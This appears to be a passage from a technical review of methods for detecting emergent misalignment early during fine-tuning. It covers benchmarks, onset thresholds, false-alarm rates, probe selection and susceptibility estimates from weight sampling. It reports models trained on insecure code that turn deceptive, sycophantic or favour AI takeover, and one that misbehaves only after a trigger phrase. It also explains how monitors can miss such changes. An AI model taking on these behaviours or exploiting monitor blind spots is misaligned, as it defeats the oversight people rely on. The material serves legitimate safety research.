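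Lead time depends on the absolute misalignment rate chosen to mark onset. If the rate starts at 0.1% and doubles every 20 steps, it passes 1% at about step 66 and 6% at about step 118, so an alarm at step 60 has a lead of 6 or 58 steps, depending on the threshold. A judge that flags twice as many answers would move both onsets 20 steps earlier. The 6-step lead would then become a 14-step delay, even though the model and the alarm had not changed.

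### One rate for many behaviours

The choice of questions can matter more than the choice of judge. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* introduces EMERGE, a benchmark of 3,202 test items that measures eight behaviours separately: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, help with mass-casualty weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination (making up facts) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The team fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets, producing 104 models, and scored them all with two judges.

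Three features of EMERGE are useful for defining an onset. For each fine-tuned model, the team drops test items from the same subject area as the training data, so that bad medical advice from a model trained to give it doesn't count as broad misalignment. It also trains a benign control for every dataset, in all but one case on the same prompts with good answers. And it measures change from the original model, as a fraction of the room left to get worse:

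shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 60% to 80% is therefore a shift of 0.5. Starting rates differ widely between behaviours. Before any fine-tuning, the models almost never expressed anti-human views but already gave deceptive answers on 40 to 70% of the deception items, which pressure a model to deny something it knows. A fixed threshold of 6% would put the onset of deception before training began.

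The team then compared these profiles with the rate on the eight questions from the original emergent misalignment work. The rate tracked the overall size of the change fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84 across the 104 models, but was much worse at showing which behaviours had changed. Averaged over the eight models, the rate was 0.00 for both the insecure-code dataset and a dataset of bad mathematics answers, yet discrimination shifted by 0.18 with the first and deception by 0.31 with the second. When two models had identical rates, the behaviour on which they differed most typically differed by 0.28, four times what sampling noise would produce.

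This is a serious problem for claims that a monitor gives early warning. If a monitor raised an alarm during one of those insecure-code runs, a team relying on the eight questions would count it as a false alarm, while a team testing for discrimination might count it as a success.

EMERGE's results were less sensitive to scoring than Gupta's example might suggest. EMERGE tested fifteen combinations of cut-offs for alignment and coherence, and at most two adjacent models in the ranking of eight swapped places. The two judges produced the same ranking. Agreement with a human annotator was only moderate, at about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it was lower for deception. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so the results don't show how much the profiles vary by chance.

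Even the format of a question changes the misalignment rate. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report that asking for answers formatted as Python code raised the rate in all their insecure-code models, including some that had seemed unaffected. In a more extreme case from the team's conference slides, a pretrained model fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 58% of the time when the prompt labelled the speakers as a user and an assistant, but 6% of the time when it labelled them as two users.

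### Why gradual change can look sudden

A steady internal change can produce a sudden jump in graded answers. Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of an aligned one) rise by 0.1 at every training step, starting from −8. A team that samples 400 answers would see roughly this:

| Training step | Log-odds | True misalignment rate | Expected misaligned answers out of 400 | Chance of seeing none |
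|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 0.03% | 0.1 | 87% |
| 20 | −6 | 0.25% | 1 | 37% |
| 40 | −4 | 1.8% | 7 | under 0.1% |
| 60 | −2 | 12% | 48 | 0% |
| 80 | 0 | 50% | 200 | 0% |

On a graph, the misalignment rate barely changes for 40 steps and then rises sharply, even though its log-odds rise at the same speed throughout. The cut-off on the judge's score hides gradual change in the same way.

Scoring the model's probabilities directly avoids both effects. The slides show two ways to do this. In the first, the model chooses between answer A, that AI should help humanity, and answer B, that AI should take over, and the researchers record the probability of each letter. In the second, the researchers write most of an answer themselves and stop just before the word that decides its meaning. For example, an assistant that has been granted a wish begins to say what it wants done to its enemies, and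 the researchers compare the probabilities of "torture" and "convince". Neither method needs a judge, but both depend on the researchers' wording, and a model might rarely produce such sentences on its own.

Betley's team used both methods on a 32-billion-parameter model, testing a checkpoint every 10 steps in five runs on insecure code and five on secure code. The probabilities moved quickly at the start of training on both datasets. The two groups separated only after about 40 steps, when the probability of misaligned choices kept climbing in the insecure-code runs and levelled off or fell in the secure-code runs. An alarm that responded to the first movement would also have gone off in every secure-code run. Finer scoring showed change sooner, but telling which change mattered required a comparison with the secure-code runs.

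### Hallucination before malice

Another way to get an earlier signal is to watch for a different symptom. Geunwoo Park, Pranay Chauhan and Haihao Liu tried this in *Tracking the Emergence and Evolution of Misaligned Traits throughout Model Training* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on medical and mathematical data. Each subject had clean, mildly misaligned and strongly misaligned versions, for six runs in total. They saved a checkpoint every two training steps, and a judge scored each one from 0 to 100 for hallucination and for "evil", meaning active attempts to harm or manipulate.

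In the medical runs on misaligned data, hallucination scores rose sharply from step 2 and peaked at around 95. Evil scores began to rise at steps 14 to 16 and reached 31 in the mild run and 47 in the strong one by step 20. In mathematics, hallucination rose above 60 while evil stayed close to zero.

The study's abstract gives the lag in the medical runs as about 18 to 22 checkpoints, which would be 36 to 44 steps. On the slides, the onsets are only 12 to 14 steps apart, or six or seven checkpoints. The longer figure may come from comparing other points on the curves, but the slides give no onset threshold to confirm this. The order of the two symptoms seems reliable in these runs, but the length of the lag is uncertain by a factor of three.

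A rise in hallucination is worth knowing about in its own right, but it is useful as a warning of malicious answers only if it separates runs that turn malicious from runs that don't. In Park's study, hallucination rose in all four runs on misaligned data, but substantial malice followed only in the two medical runs. Using hallucination to predict malice would therefore have given two correct warnings and two false alarms.

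Hallucination might still distinguish bad training data from good, although the evidence conflicts. Wang and colleagues found that it increased with any amount of fine-tuning, benign or malicious, so they subtracted the scores of a secure-code model. In EMERGE, the average shift in hallucination was 0.25 for models trained on bad answers and 0.03 for the benign controls. The two studies used different models, datasets and tests, so a developer would have to measure the effect of benign training on their own model.

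A model that learns false medical answers is learning to make things up, so part of the early rise probably reflects how well it has learned its training data. Other early changes may be no more specific to misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Arnold and Lörch in which alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. Those earlier changes would precede misalignment, but fine-tuning on harmless data can also change a model's style.

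An early symptom of this kind is best used to decide when to test more thoroughly, and would be a poor reason to stop a run. If the hallucination rate jumps, a team can sample thousands of answers instead of hundreds at the next few checkpoints.

### Lead time and false alarms

The lead time is the step at which the behaviour reaches its threshold minus the step at which the alarm goes off. If the behaviour reaches its threshold at step 100, an alarm at step 60 has a lead time of 40 steps, and one at step 110 has a lead time of −10.

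Widely spaced checkpoints make the lead look longer than it is, because the behaviour could have crossed the threshold at any time since the previous checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a checkpoint about every five steps, so a measured lead of five steps could actually be close to zero. The measured onset also depends on sample size, because they defined it by statistical significance. Using four times their 720 completions per test would halve the smallest difference they could detect and might move the onset earlier.

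Chance differences between runs can be larger than either of these effects. In Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without a significant loss of alignment was step 24 with one random seed and step 12 with the other, so the lead time in one run does little to predict the lead time in the next.

Lead times measured in steps also can't be compared directly across studies. One step covered 128 examples for Schreiber and Goldstein but 16 for Gupta and colleagues, so ten steps of warning would be 1,280 examples in one case and 160 in the other. The training method matters too, since Wang and colleagues saw misalignment appear in far fewer steps under supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) than under reinforcement learning (training on rewards).

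Lead times mean little without a false alarm rate, because a monitor that raised an alarm at step 1 of every run, harmless or not, would have the longest possible lead times and never miss a case. The false alarm rate can be much higher per run than per checkpoint. If a monitor wrongly raises an alarm at 2% of checkpoints, the chance that a benign run has at least one false alarm over 50 independent checks is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. To keep that chance at 5%, the rate per checkpoint would have to be about 0.1%.

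Real checkpoints are not independent, since neighbouring ones have similar weights. This lowers the false-alarm rate per run, but measuring by how much requires testing benign runs. Tracking more quantities raises the rate again. If a team watched eight behaviours, each with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm at each checkpoint, a run of 50 checkpoints would almost certainly produce at least one.

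If the errors are independent, requiring two alarms in a row cuts the 64% to about 2%. It also shortens the lead time by one checkpoint interval. If a random deviation tends to last for several checkpoints, the second alarm adds little information. Critical slowing down would produce such lasting deviations, so this safeguard may work worst for the signals recommended on theoretical grounds.

How much a false alarm rate matters depends on how often runs go wrong. Suppose one run in 100 develops the unwanted behaviour and the monitor catches 90% of such runs. If 64% of benign runs also trigger it, only about one alarm in 70 is real. If 5% of benign runs trigger it, about one alarm in six or seven is real.

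Showing that a monitor has a low false alarm rate takes many benign runs. If it raises no alarms in 20 of them, its true false alarm rate per run could still be as high as 14%. Behaviour can also shift when the training data is benign. One of EMERGE's controls, a 14-billion-weight model trained on secure code, shifted by 0.275 on average across the behaviours, more than the 0.233 average for models trained on bad data. No other control exceeded 0.09. A monitor that flagged that run would have detected a real change in behaviour, so the team has to decide beforehand whether to count such a flag as a false alarm.

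### Choosing the probe examples

A change in the model can't be detected if it affects none of the probe examples. For example, one model in Betley's experiments misbehaved only after a trigger phrase. If no probe contains the phrase, the model's losses on the probe set, and the responses of those losses to a perturbation, can be the same as a harmless model's, in which case measuring them more precisely doesn't help.

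The most obvious probes are those written for a named behaviour, such as questions about power or deception. They are sensitive and easy to interpret, but they cover only the behaviours somebody thought to test for. Their distance from the training data also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal representations from before fine-tuning to measure how far each test prompt was from the centre of the training data. Closer prompts tended to draw more misbehaviour after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Zhang and colleagues found something similar using the overlap between the activations for training and test prompts.

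Probes close to the training data should therefore react most strongly. EMERGE removes them because they are also the most likely to reflect the narrow task instead of a broader change. For a dataset that covered many subjects and taught models to hallucinate, this rule left only 23 of the 400 hallucination items. Since Li's distances can be computed before fine-tuning, a team could choose probes at several distances in advance and see how far any change spreads.

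Random samples of ordinary text or user requests don't depend on anyone's guesses. The trait-space paper takes a related approach, reading the model's activations on 115 neutral prompts at every checkpoint. But random samples often miss rare situations. If a behaviour affects one input in 1,000, a random set of 500 has only a 39% chance of including such an input. Even if the set includes one, averaging over all 500 inputs dilutes the change 500-fold.

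A third option is to start with a large random pool and let an algorithm find examples whose losses or responses change together, as researchers have done with clusters of tokens. A change in 20 related examples is much easier to see when they are grouped than when they are averaged with thousands of others, and nobody has to name the behaviour first. But someone still has to work out what each group means, and the method can't find a behaviour that is absent from the pool. An algorithm that searches thousands of possible groups will also find some that changed by chance. Researchers can guard against this by forming the groups on one set of runs and testing them on another.

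No single type of probe covers everything, so it makes sense to combine targeted probes for known dangers with a random pool for the rest. The mixture has to stay fixed during the run, because otherwise a change in the average could come from the examples rather than the model.

### Checking that the perturbation is small enough

The last thing to choose is the size of the perturbation. A measured response approximates a susceptibility only if the change in the measured quantity, Q, is proportional to the perturbation, h. Halving the perturbation tests this. If raising the share of legal text from 10% to 12% lowers the loss on a probe by 0.010, raising it to 11% should lower the loss by about 0.005. If the loss falls by 0.008 instead, the first perturbation was too large.

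The one-weight well with steepening walls shows how this works near a transition. At k = 0.1, where the true susceptibility is 10, successively smaller pushes give:

| Push h | Shift of the minimum | Measured response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.280 | 5.6 |
| 0.025 | 0.186 | 7.4 |
| 0.0125 | 0.111 | 8.9 |
| 0.005 | 0.049 | 9.8 |

Halving the push from 0.05 to 0.025 raises the measured response by a third, which reveals the problem. At k = 1, far from the transition, the same two pushes give responses within 0.3% of each other. A push that passes the test early in training can therefore fail it later, when the response matters most, so researchers need to repeat the test as training proceeds.

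Smaller perturbations are harder to measure. If random error in Q stays the same, halving h doubles the error in the response, so keeping the same precision takes four times as many samples. This makes misalignment rates especially unsuitable. At a true rate of 0.5%, the standard error from 400 answers is 0.35 percentage points, which would hide the effect of any small perturbation. Losses and log-probabilities can reveal much smaller changes because they vary continuously and don't depend on which answer the model gives.

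## Estimating the response to a data shift from one checkpoint

Directly measuring how a model responds to a change in its training data requires a new training run for each change. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed how to estimate the response to a vanishingly small data shift from a single checkpoint, with no further training. They sample many weight settings close to the checkpoint and measure how two losses vary together across them. They developed the method to map the internal structure of small language models and did not test whether it can detect unwanted behaviour.

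### The definition

Let q be the training distribution and q′ a probe distribution, such as legal text. The perturbation mixes them:

q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′

Legal text, the probe, replaces a fraction h of the training data, so h = 0.01 means that 1% is replaced. If L(w) is the average loss on the original training data at weights w, and L′(w) is the average loss on the probe, then the average loss on the mixture is L(w) + hΔL(w), where ΔL = L′ − L.

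Baker and colleagues use a posterior in which the probability of w is proportional to

e^(−nβ(L(w) + hΔL(w))) × prior(w)

Here n is the number of examples and β is an inverse temperature. Only the product nβ matters below, and 1/(nβ) corresponds to the temperature T in the one-weight well.

The last ingredient is an observable φ, which can be any quantity that depends on the weights, such as the loss on a set of questions. Its average under the posterior is ⟨φ⟩_h. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average changes as the shift begins, divided by nβ:

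χ = (1/nβ) × ∂⟨φ⟩_h/∂h, evaluated at h = 0

This definition also applies outside language. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) uses it for networks that model physical systems, where h can be a physical quantity such as the probability that a lattice site is occupied.

### Why no retraining is needed

The derivation takes a few lines of calculus. Written out, the average is

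⟨φ⟩_h = ∫ φ e^(−nβ(L + hΔL)) prior dw ÷ ∫ e^(−nβ(L + hΔL)) prior dw

Differentiating the exponential with respect to h brings down a factor of −nβΔL. At h = 0, the change in the numerator therefore contributes −nβ⟨φΔL⟩ to the derivative. The change in the denominator contributes +nβ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩. Adding the two and dividing by nβ gives

χ = −(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩) = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Every average on the right-hand side uses the posterior for the original data, so samples from that posterior are enough to calculate the response to legal text, or to any other probe, without training on the mixture. This is the fluctuation-dissipation relation again, with a shift in the data instead of a push on a weight.

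In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) explain the minus sign using a sample of weight settings. Shifting the data towards the probe makes settings with an above-average ΔL less probable and the others more probable. If φ tends to be high where ΔL is high, the average of φ falls. If the two are unrelated, the probabilities still change but the average of φ does not.

The result is exact for the posterior, but it doesn't predict what SGD would do if someone trained on the mixture.

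### Sampling near the checkpoint

Nobody can sample the full posterior of a neural network, and most of it would have little to do with the checkpoint anyway. Baker and colleagues therefore choose a prior that pulls the weights towards the checkpoint w\*. This gives the local posterior, proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²)

where γ sets the strength of the pull. They draw from it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts at the checkpoint and repeats the update

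w_new = w − (ε/2)[nβ∇L_m(w) + γ(w − w\*)] + noise

The first term in the brackets is the gradient of the loss on a random batch of m examples, so it moves the weights to reduce the loss, as in ordinary training. The second term pulls them back towards the checkpoint. The noise is Gaussian with variance ε for each weight, and it keeps the weights moving instead of settling at a minimum. If ε is small and the chain runs long enough, it visits weight settings approximately in proportion to their local posterior probability.

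At each recorded draw, the program evaluates φ and ΔL on batches of data. It calculates their covariance within each chain, averages over the chains and reverses the sign. Baker and colleagues ran four chains of 200 draws each, with γ = 300, nβ = 30, ε = 0.001 and batches of 64.

The derivation uses the loss over the whole data distribution, but a program can only compute the loss on a finite sample. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026), a primer on the theory, cites a proof that the estimate approaches the true susceptibility when nβ grows large while β shrinks. The proof justifies using the sample loss in that limit, but it doesn't give the error for a particular model and a few hundred draws.

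### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. The checkpoint has a training loss of 3.00, φ is the excess training loss L(w) − L(w\*), and the probe is legal text. The last column is each draw's deviation from its chain's average φ times its deviation from the average ΔL.

| Chain and draw | Training loss | Legal-text loss | φ | ΔL | Product of deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first | 3.02 | 3.52 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.0012 |
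| 1, second | 3.04 | 3.57 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.0001 |
| 1, third | 3.06 | 3.61 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.0001 |
| 1, fourth | 3.08 | 3.66 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.0012 |
| 2, first | 3.03 | 3.54 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.0006 |
| 2, second | 3.05 | 3.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 2, third | 3.05 | 3.58 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 2, fourth | 3.07 | 3.64 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.0006 |

Both chains have an average φ of 0.05 and an average ΔL of 0.54. The covariance is 0.00065 in the first chain and 0.0003 in the second, so the estimated susceptibility is about −0.00048. Multiplying by nβ = 30 gives a slope of about −0.014 for ⟨φ⟩. If legal text replaced 10% of the data, the average excess loss should fall by about 0.0014.

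Reweighting the draws shows where this number comes from. For h = 0.1, each draw in the first chain gets a weight of e^(−3ΔL), and the weighted average of φ falls from 0.0500 to 0.0481. The covariance formula predicts the same fall for that chain. If legal text replaced all the training data (h = 1), the formula would predict a fall of 0.0195, while reweighting gives 0.017. A susceptibility is only the initial slope of the average of φ as h increases from zero, and the estimate doesn't show how large h can get before the response stops being linear.

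The two chains' estimates also differ by a factor of two, which is unsurprising with four draws each. Real estimates use hundreds of draws because a covariance is much harder to estimate precisely than an average.

### Measuring one part of the model

Baker and colleagues chose attention heads to study how separate parts of a model respond. These heads carry information from earlier tokens in a text to later ones. For each head, φ is the excess training loss when only that head's weights move and all other weights stay at their trained values.

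This requires two kinds of chain. A restricted chain moves only the head's weights, and an unrestricted chain moves everything. The estimate is

−(average of φΔL) + (average of φ) × (average of ΔL in the unrestricted chains)

where the first two averages come from the restricted chains.

This equals the negative of an ordinary covariance only if ΔL has the same average in both kinds of chain. If the draws in the table came from restricted chains, and the unrestricted chains had an average ΔL of 0.56 instead of 0.54, the estimate would change from about −0.0005 to +0.0005. Because a small difference between the chains can reverse the sign, a program should report both parts of the estimate.

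The estimate also omits a factor that multiplies each head's response in the exact formula. This factor is the posterior's probability density where all the other weights have their trained values. Neither the language-model studies nor *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026), which applies the method to simple programs, computes it. Elliott and Murfet point out that the factor is the same for every probe, so omitting it doesn't affect which data a head responds to most. Rescaling each head's responses to a common spread removes the factor.

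That works for mapping structure but is awkward for an alarm, because the missing factor can change between checkpoints, so a head's estimated response could grow or shrink differently from its true one. Rescaling separately at each checkpoint removes this problem, but it also removes any overall growth in sensitivity, which is the sign to look for according to the theory of early warning.

### Single tokens and the meaning of the sign

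Instead of a whole dataset, the probe can be a single token in its context, such as "length" after "wave". The per-token susceptibility is

χ(x, y) = −Cov(φ, ℓ(x, y) − L)

where ℓ(x, y) is the loss on token y after context x. Averaging these values over a probe distribution gives the susceptibility for that distribution, so one set of per-token values covers every dataset made from those tokens.

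To interpret the sign, Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average over all tokens. A negative value then means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss tend to make the token less likely. They call this expression, because the head seems to help predict the token. A positive value means that the same changes tend to make the token more likely. They call this suppression, because the head seems to lower the token's probability, perhaps by favouring a different continuation.

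A token's susceptibility can be positive or negative depending on context. On text from scientific papers, one head had positive susceptibilities for "to" as an English word and negative ones for "to" in LaTeX, the typesetting language, where "\to" draws an arrow. Baker and colleagues also tested whether the sign matched a simpler measure, the head's direct effect on the model's score for each token. They found almost no relation, so "expression" and "suppression" describe how losses vary together and shouldn't be read as explaining the mechanism.

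Positive and negative susceptibilities can cancel when averaged. For one head, the positive susceptibilities on a sample of ordinary web text added up to about 128,000 and the negative ones to about −130,000, so the susceptibility for web text as a whole was close to zero even though many individual tokens had large values. A monitor that recorded only the dataset average could miss large changes that offset each other, which is another reason to group the probe examples before averaging.

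### Finding a known circuit in a small model

Baker and colleagues tested the method on a language model with 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads each. The probes were subsets of the Pile, a public collection of text that includes computer code, court opinions, patents, emails and mathematics problems. The researchers sampled 20,000 tokens from each subset, estimated every head's response to each token, and put the results in a table with one row per token and one column per head.

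They then applied principal component analysis, which looks for combinations of heads whose responses rise and fall together and ranks them by how much of the variation they explain. They analysed the two layers separately:

| Component | Share of variance, first layer | Share of variance, second layer | Main pattern in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Beginnings and ends of words |
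| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Repeated sequences versus word endings |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets, among others |

The second component separated a known mechanism, the induction circuit, from the rest of the model. An induction circuit continues repeated sequences. If "Baker" followed "Garrett" earlier in a text, the circuit raises the probability of "Baker" the next time "Garrett" appears. Earlier work had found five heads in this model's circuit. All five had positive loadings on the second component, meaning they moved with it, and the other eleven had negative loadings. If the signs were random, this division would appear about once in 16,000 tries. The same separation appeared in three more models trained from different random seeds.

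This is good evidence that susceptibilities can reveal real structure, especially as they correlated very weakly with the tokens' losses and with the effect of deleting a head. But the researchers could recognise the circuit because they already knew it. The circuit also accounted for less than 2% of the variance in either layer, so a monitor that summed all the responses would mostly follow the first component and could easily miss a change as large as this circuit's formation.

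Baker and colleagues interpret the first component as the model's knowledge of where words begin and end. Some of it may instead come from the estimator, because every head's estimate includes the same averages from the unrestricted chains, multiplied by that head's average φ. This pushes the estimates for all heads in the same direction on a given token.

### Clusters in larger models

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, looked for structure without knowing in advance what it should be. They used Pythia-14M, a public language model with 14 million weights, and estimated the responses of 32 components to 780,000 tokens from 13 subsets of the Pile. This gave each token a list of 32 numbers. They linked each token to the 45 tokens with the most similar lists, then searched for groups of tokens with many links to each other and few to other tokens.

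The method produced 510 clusters, many of which grouped tokens by function instead of spelling. The opening bracket in a function such as f(x) fell into a different cluster from the bracket in a list label such as (a). "Will", "must", "should" and "would" shared a cluster when they followed a subject. The letters h, u and y shared another when they stood for variables after a multiplication sign. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that described more than 90% of their tokens.

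As an independent check, the team compared the clusters with features found by sparse autoencoders. A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active, relative to the surrounding text, on at least 80% of the cluster's sampled tokens. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match, and most of the matching features were active on fewer than 5% of tokens from other clusters. The features came from a model with 70 million weights because none were available for the smaller model used for the clusters, so some clusters may have lacked a match only because the two models differ. The comparison also doesn't show how many features the clusters missed, because it only checked whether each cluster had a matching feature.

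A second check tested whether the loss landscape matters. Setting nβ to zero removed the loss from the sampler and left random noise around the checkpoint. This produced only 288 clusters, which were smaller and less varied, and it failed to separate opening quotation marks from closing ones, as the full method had done. The landscape therefore adds information, though sampling without it still produced more than half as many clusters as the full method.

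The team also rebuilt the links using responses from each of five larger models, with up to 1.4 billion weights. Tokens from the same Pythia-14M cluster still tended to be linked to each other, unlike random groups of tokens. But when the team searched for clusters from scratch in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358, and most of the patterns had already appeared in the smallest model. Larger models have presumably learned more patterns, so the method seems to miss more of them as models grow. Gordon and colleagues suggest this is because sampling becomes harder with more weights and distances between longer lists of responses are noisier.

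None of these patterns concerns unwanted behaviour. Both studies used models trained only to predict text from the Pile, and the clusters contain items such as brackets, prepositions and HTML tags. Neither team trained a model to misbehave or checked whether a harmful tendency produces a recognisable response. A harmful tendency might produce one if the model learned it as a distinct pattern and the probe set contained examples of it.

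Even then, the theory behind the clusters gives no reason to expect much lead time. Gordon and colleagues expect the response to a pattern to be near zero until the model develops internal structure for it, and to grow as that structure forms. The response would therefore appear at the same time as the internal change, and would provide a warning only if the structure took a while to affect the model's answers.

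### Influence functions, and choosing what to measure

Influence functions are an older way to answer the similar question of how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The classical formula multiplies the slope of φ by the slope of the example's loss and divides by the curvature of the training loss. With many weights, dividing by the curvature means inverting a very large matrix, the Hessian. For neural networks, this takes a lot of computation and is often impossible, because the loss is completely flat in some directions and the Hessian therefore has no inverse.

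A susceptibility uses a covariance instead of the matrix inverse, and the covariance remains well defined in flat directions. Elliott and Murfet show that when the loss has no flat directions and nβ is large, the two agree up to a factor of 1/(nβ). If φ is the loss on a test example and the perturbation gives more weight to a training example, the susceptibility becomes the Bayesian influence function, which researchers use to trace a model's outputs to its training data. Nadaf's estimate of how the first step of fine-tuning would change misaligned answers also multiplies two slopes but omits the curvature.

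This connection shows a problem with using the head measurements as early warnings. The training loss has zero slope at a minimum, so the classical formula gives zero when φ is the excess training loss. In the parabolic one-weight well, the average excess loss is T/2 regardless of curvature, and a small sideways push doesn't change it to first order. The tenfold growth in response predicted for a flattening well would therefore not appear.

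Susceptibilities of the excess loss depend on finer details, such as whether the well is lopsided and whether the probe's loss curves more sharply than the training loss. This may be why they are good at revealing structure. But an alarm for flattening needs an observable with a nonzero slope at the checkpoint, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer. The definition of a susceptibility allows this choice, which would also tie the measurement to the behaviour that developers care about.

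*Patterning in Practice* used this more direct kind of observable. Wang, Donoway and Murfet measured how benchmark losses responded to each training example in a 9-billion-weight reward model (a model that scores answers), then reweighted the examples to reduce the model's preference for long, heavily formatted answers. This follows *Patterning* (2026), which uses susceptibilities in reverse to choose data that will produce a desired change. The result shows that the measurements can guide a correction in a fairly large model, but because the bias was already known, it doesn't show that they can reveal a problem early.

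### What can go wrong with the estimate

Baker and colleagues say their main limitation is the quality of the sampling, and that the effect of the sampler's settings "remains poorly understood". If the step size ε is too large, the weights overshoot and the loss rises far above its value at the checkpoint, sometimes without limit. If ε is too small, the draws barely differ from each other or from the checkpoint, so the estimated covariance is too small. Halving ε while doubling the number of steps should leave a sound estimate roughly unchanged.

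The strength of the pull, γ, is harder to check and matters more for early warning. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature k, the variance of the sampled weight is 1/(nβk + γ). The loss has little effect on the variance when k is well below γ/nβ, which was 10 in Baker's experiments and between 30 and 100 in Gordon's. If the loss flattened so that k fell from 1 to 0.1, the variance would rise by 9% under Baker's settings, compared with tenfold if there were no pull.

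Weakening the pull lets the chain move further from the checkpoint, perhaps into a region unrelated to it. A developer can check whether the pull dominates a measurement by repeating it with nβ set to zero, as Gordon and colleagues did. If the results hardly change, they mostly reflect the pull.

Chains can also fail to settle. Each one starts at the checkpoint, where the loss is low, and its loss rises until the noise and the pull toward lower loss balance. Draws taken during this rise produce a false covariance, because any two losses that rise together over time will appear related. The first chain in the worked example shows this problem, with its training loss rising at every draw. Plotting the loss against the step number reveals the rise, and the usual remedy is to discard the early draws. Successive draws are also correlated, and large differences between chains are a sign of too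 few draws.

Agreement between chains is limited evidence that an estimate is accurate, because the chains all start from the same point and can all get stuck near it. Elliott and Murfet illustrate this with a simulated magnet, a 20 by 20 grid of spins that each point up or down. At low temperature, the true covariances between spins are large because the whole magnet can point either way. But the simulation stays in one of these two arrangements, so the measured covariances are far too small. Chains that sample the local posterior are confined to one basin in the same way, even when they agree with each other.

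The magnet's response also becomes less specific as it approaches a transition. Elliott and Murfet divided the grid with a wall that had a single gap, and calculated how each half would respond to a push on one spin in the left half. At moderate temperatures, the left half responded more than 25 times as strongly as the right. Near the critical temperature, both responses were large and the ratio fell towards 1. If neural networks behave similarly, the pattern of responses would be most useful for locating a change some time before it happens, and least useful when the overall signal is strongest.

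Another assumption is that the checkpoint is a minimum of the loss. An early-warning monitor would have to use checkpoints from the middle of training, which usually aren't minima because training is still lowering the loss. The problem is visible when the sampler finds weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint's, which makes φ negative. This does no direct harm in an ordinary covariance, because subtracting a constant from φ doesn't change the covariance. In the estimate for a single head, however, the average of φ multiplies the difference between the restricted and unrestricted chains, so a negative average reverses the sign of that term. The chains may also keep moving toward lower loss, in which case the draws reflect where training is heading instead of fluctuations around a settled point.

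Baker and colleagues estimate that each component needs about 100 draws, and that each draw takes roughly as much compute as one training step plus one forward pass (running the model without updating it) for every probe dataset. Measuring all 384 attention heads at a single checkpoint cost them around $2,000 for a 410-million-weight model and $5,000 for a 1.4-billion-weight model. Measuring 50 checkpoints of the larger model would cost about $250,000. They think a small selection of heads might be enough, which would reduce the cost in proportion.

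The sampler compares even less well with short fine-tuning runs. Schreiber and Goldstein's run took 40 steps, fewer than the sampler needs for a single head at a single checkpoint. An observable that involves the whole model, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer, needs only one set of chains however many probes there are. This makes it more practical than a per-head observable for repeated measurements, and it is also more relevant.

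## Following responses across training

Measuring a model's response at many checkpoints gives a history that researchers can compare with its losses and abilities to see which changed first. They have done this for small language models, an agent in a simple game and a simulator of colliding particles. Usually the internal signal and the ability changed together. In two cases the signal changed first, but neither result would work as an alarm. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a history for a model that was becoming misaligned.

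### The local learning coefficient

The first of these histories tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC), the measure of effective complexity in the free-energy formula. The LLC describes how the volume of the region around a checkpoint where the loss is at most ε above the checkpoint's own shrinks with ε. When ε is very small, halving it shrinks this volume by a factor of 2^λ, where λ is the LLC.

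In the one-weight well with loss kw²/2, the region is an interval of width 2√(2ε/k). Halving ε divides the width by √2, so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴/4, halving ε divides the width by only 2^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. A direction in which the loss doesn't change adds nothing to λ. A lower LLC therefore means a more degenerate landscape, with more ways to change the weights without raising the loss.

As the well flattens and its curvature k falls from 1 to 0.1, λ stays at 1/2. It changes only when k reaches zero, so in theory the LLC doesn't reflect the gradual flattening that causes critical slowing down.

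Estimates of the LLC behave differently. The standard estimator is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss over the local posterior − loss at the checkpoint)

and it uses the same SGLD sampling as a susceptibility. The sampler's pull towards the checkpoint changes the contribution of one parabolic direction from 1/2 to nβk / (2(nβk + γ)). With the settings that Baker and colleagues used for susceptibilities, this is 0.045 at k = 1 and 0.005 at k = 0.1, so the estimate does fall as the direction softens. But one direction can never contribute more than 1/2, and the game-playing agent described below had an estimated LLC of 475. The estimate can reveal changes that involve many directions at once, but it would miss the softening of a single one.

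Measuring the LLC involves no perturbation, so the LLC is not itself a response. The per-head susceptibilities in the previous section measure, up to a constant, how fast the LLC of one part of the model changes as the data shifts.

### Stages in small transformers

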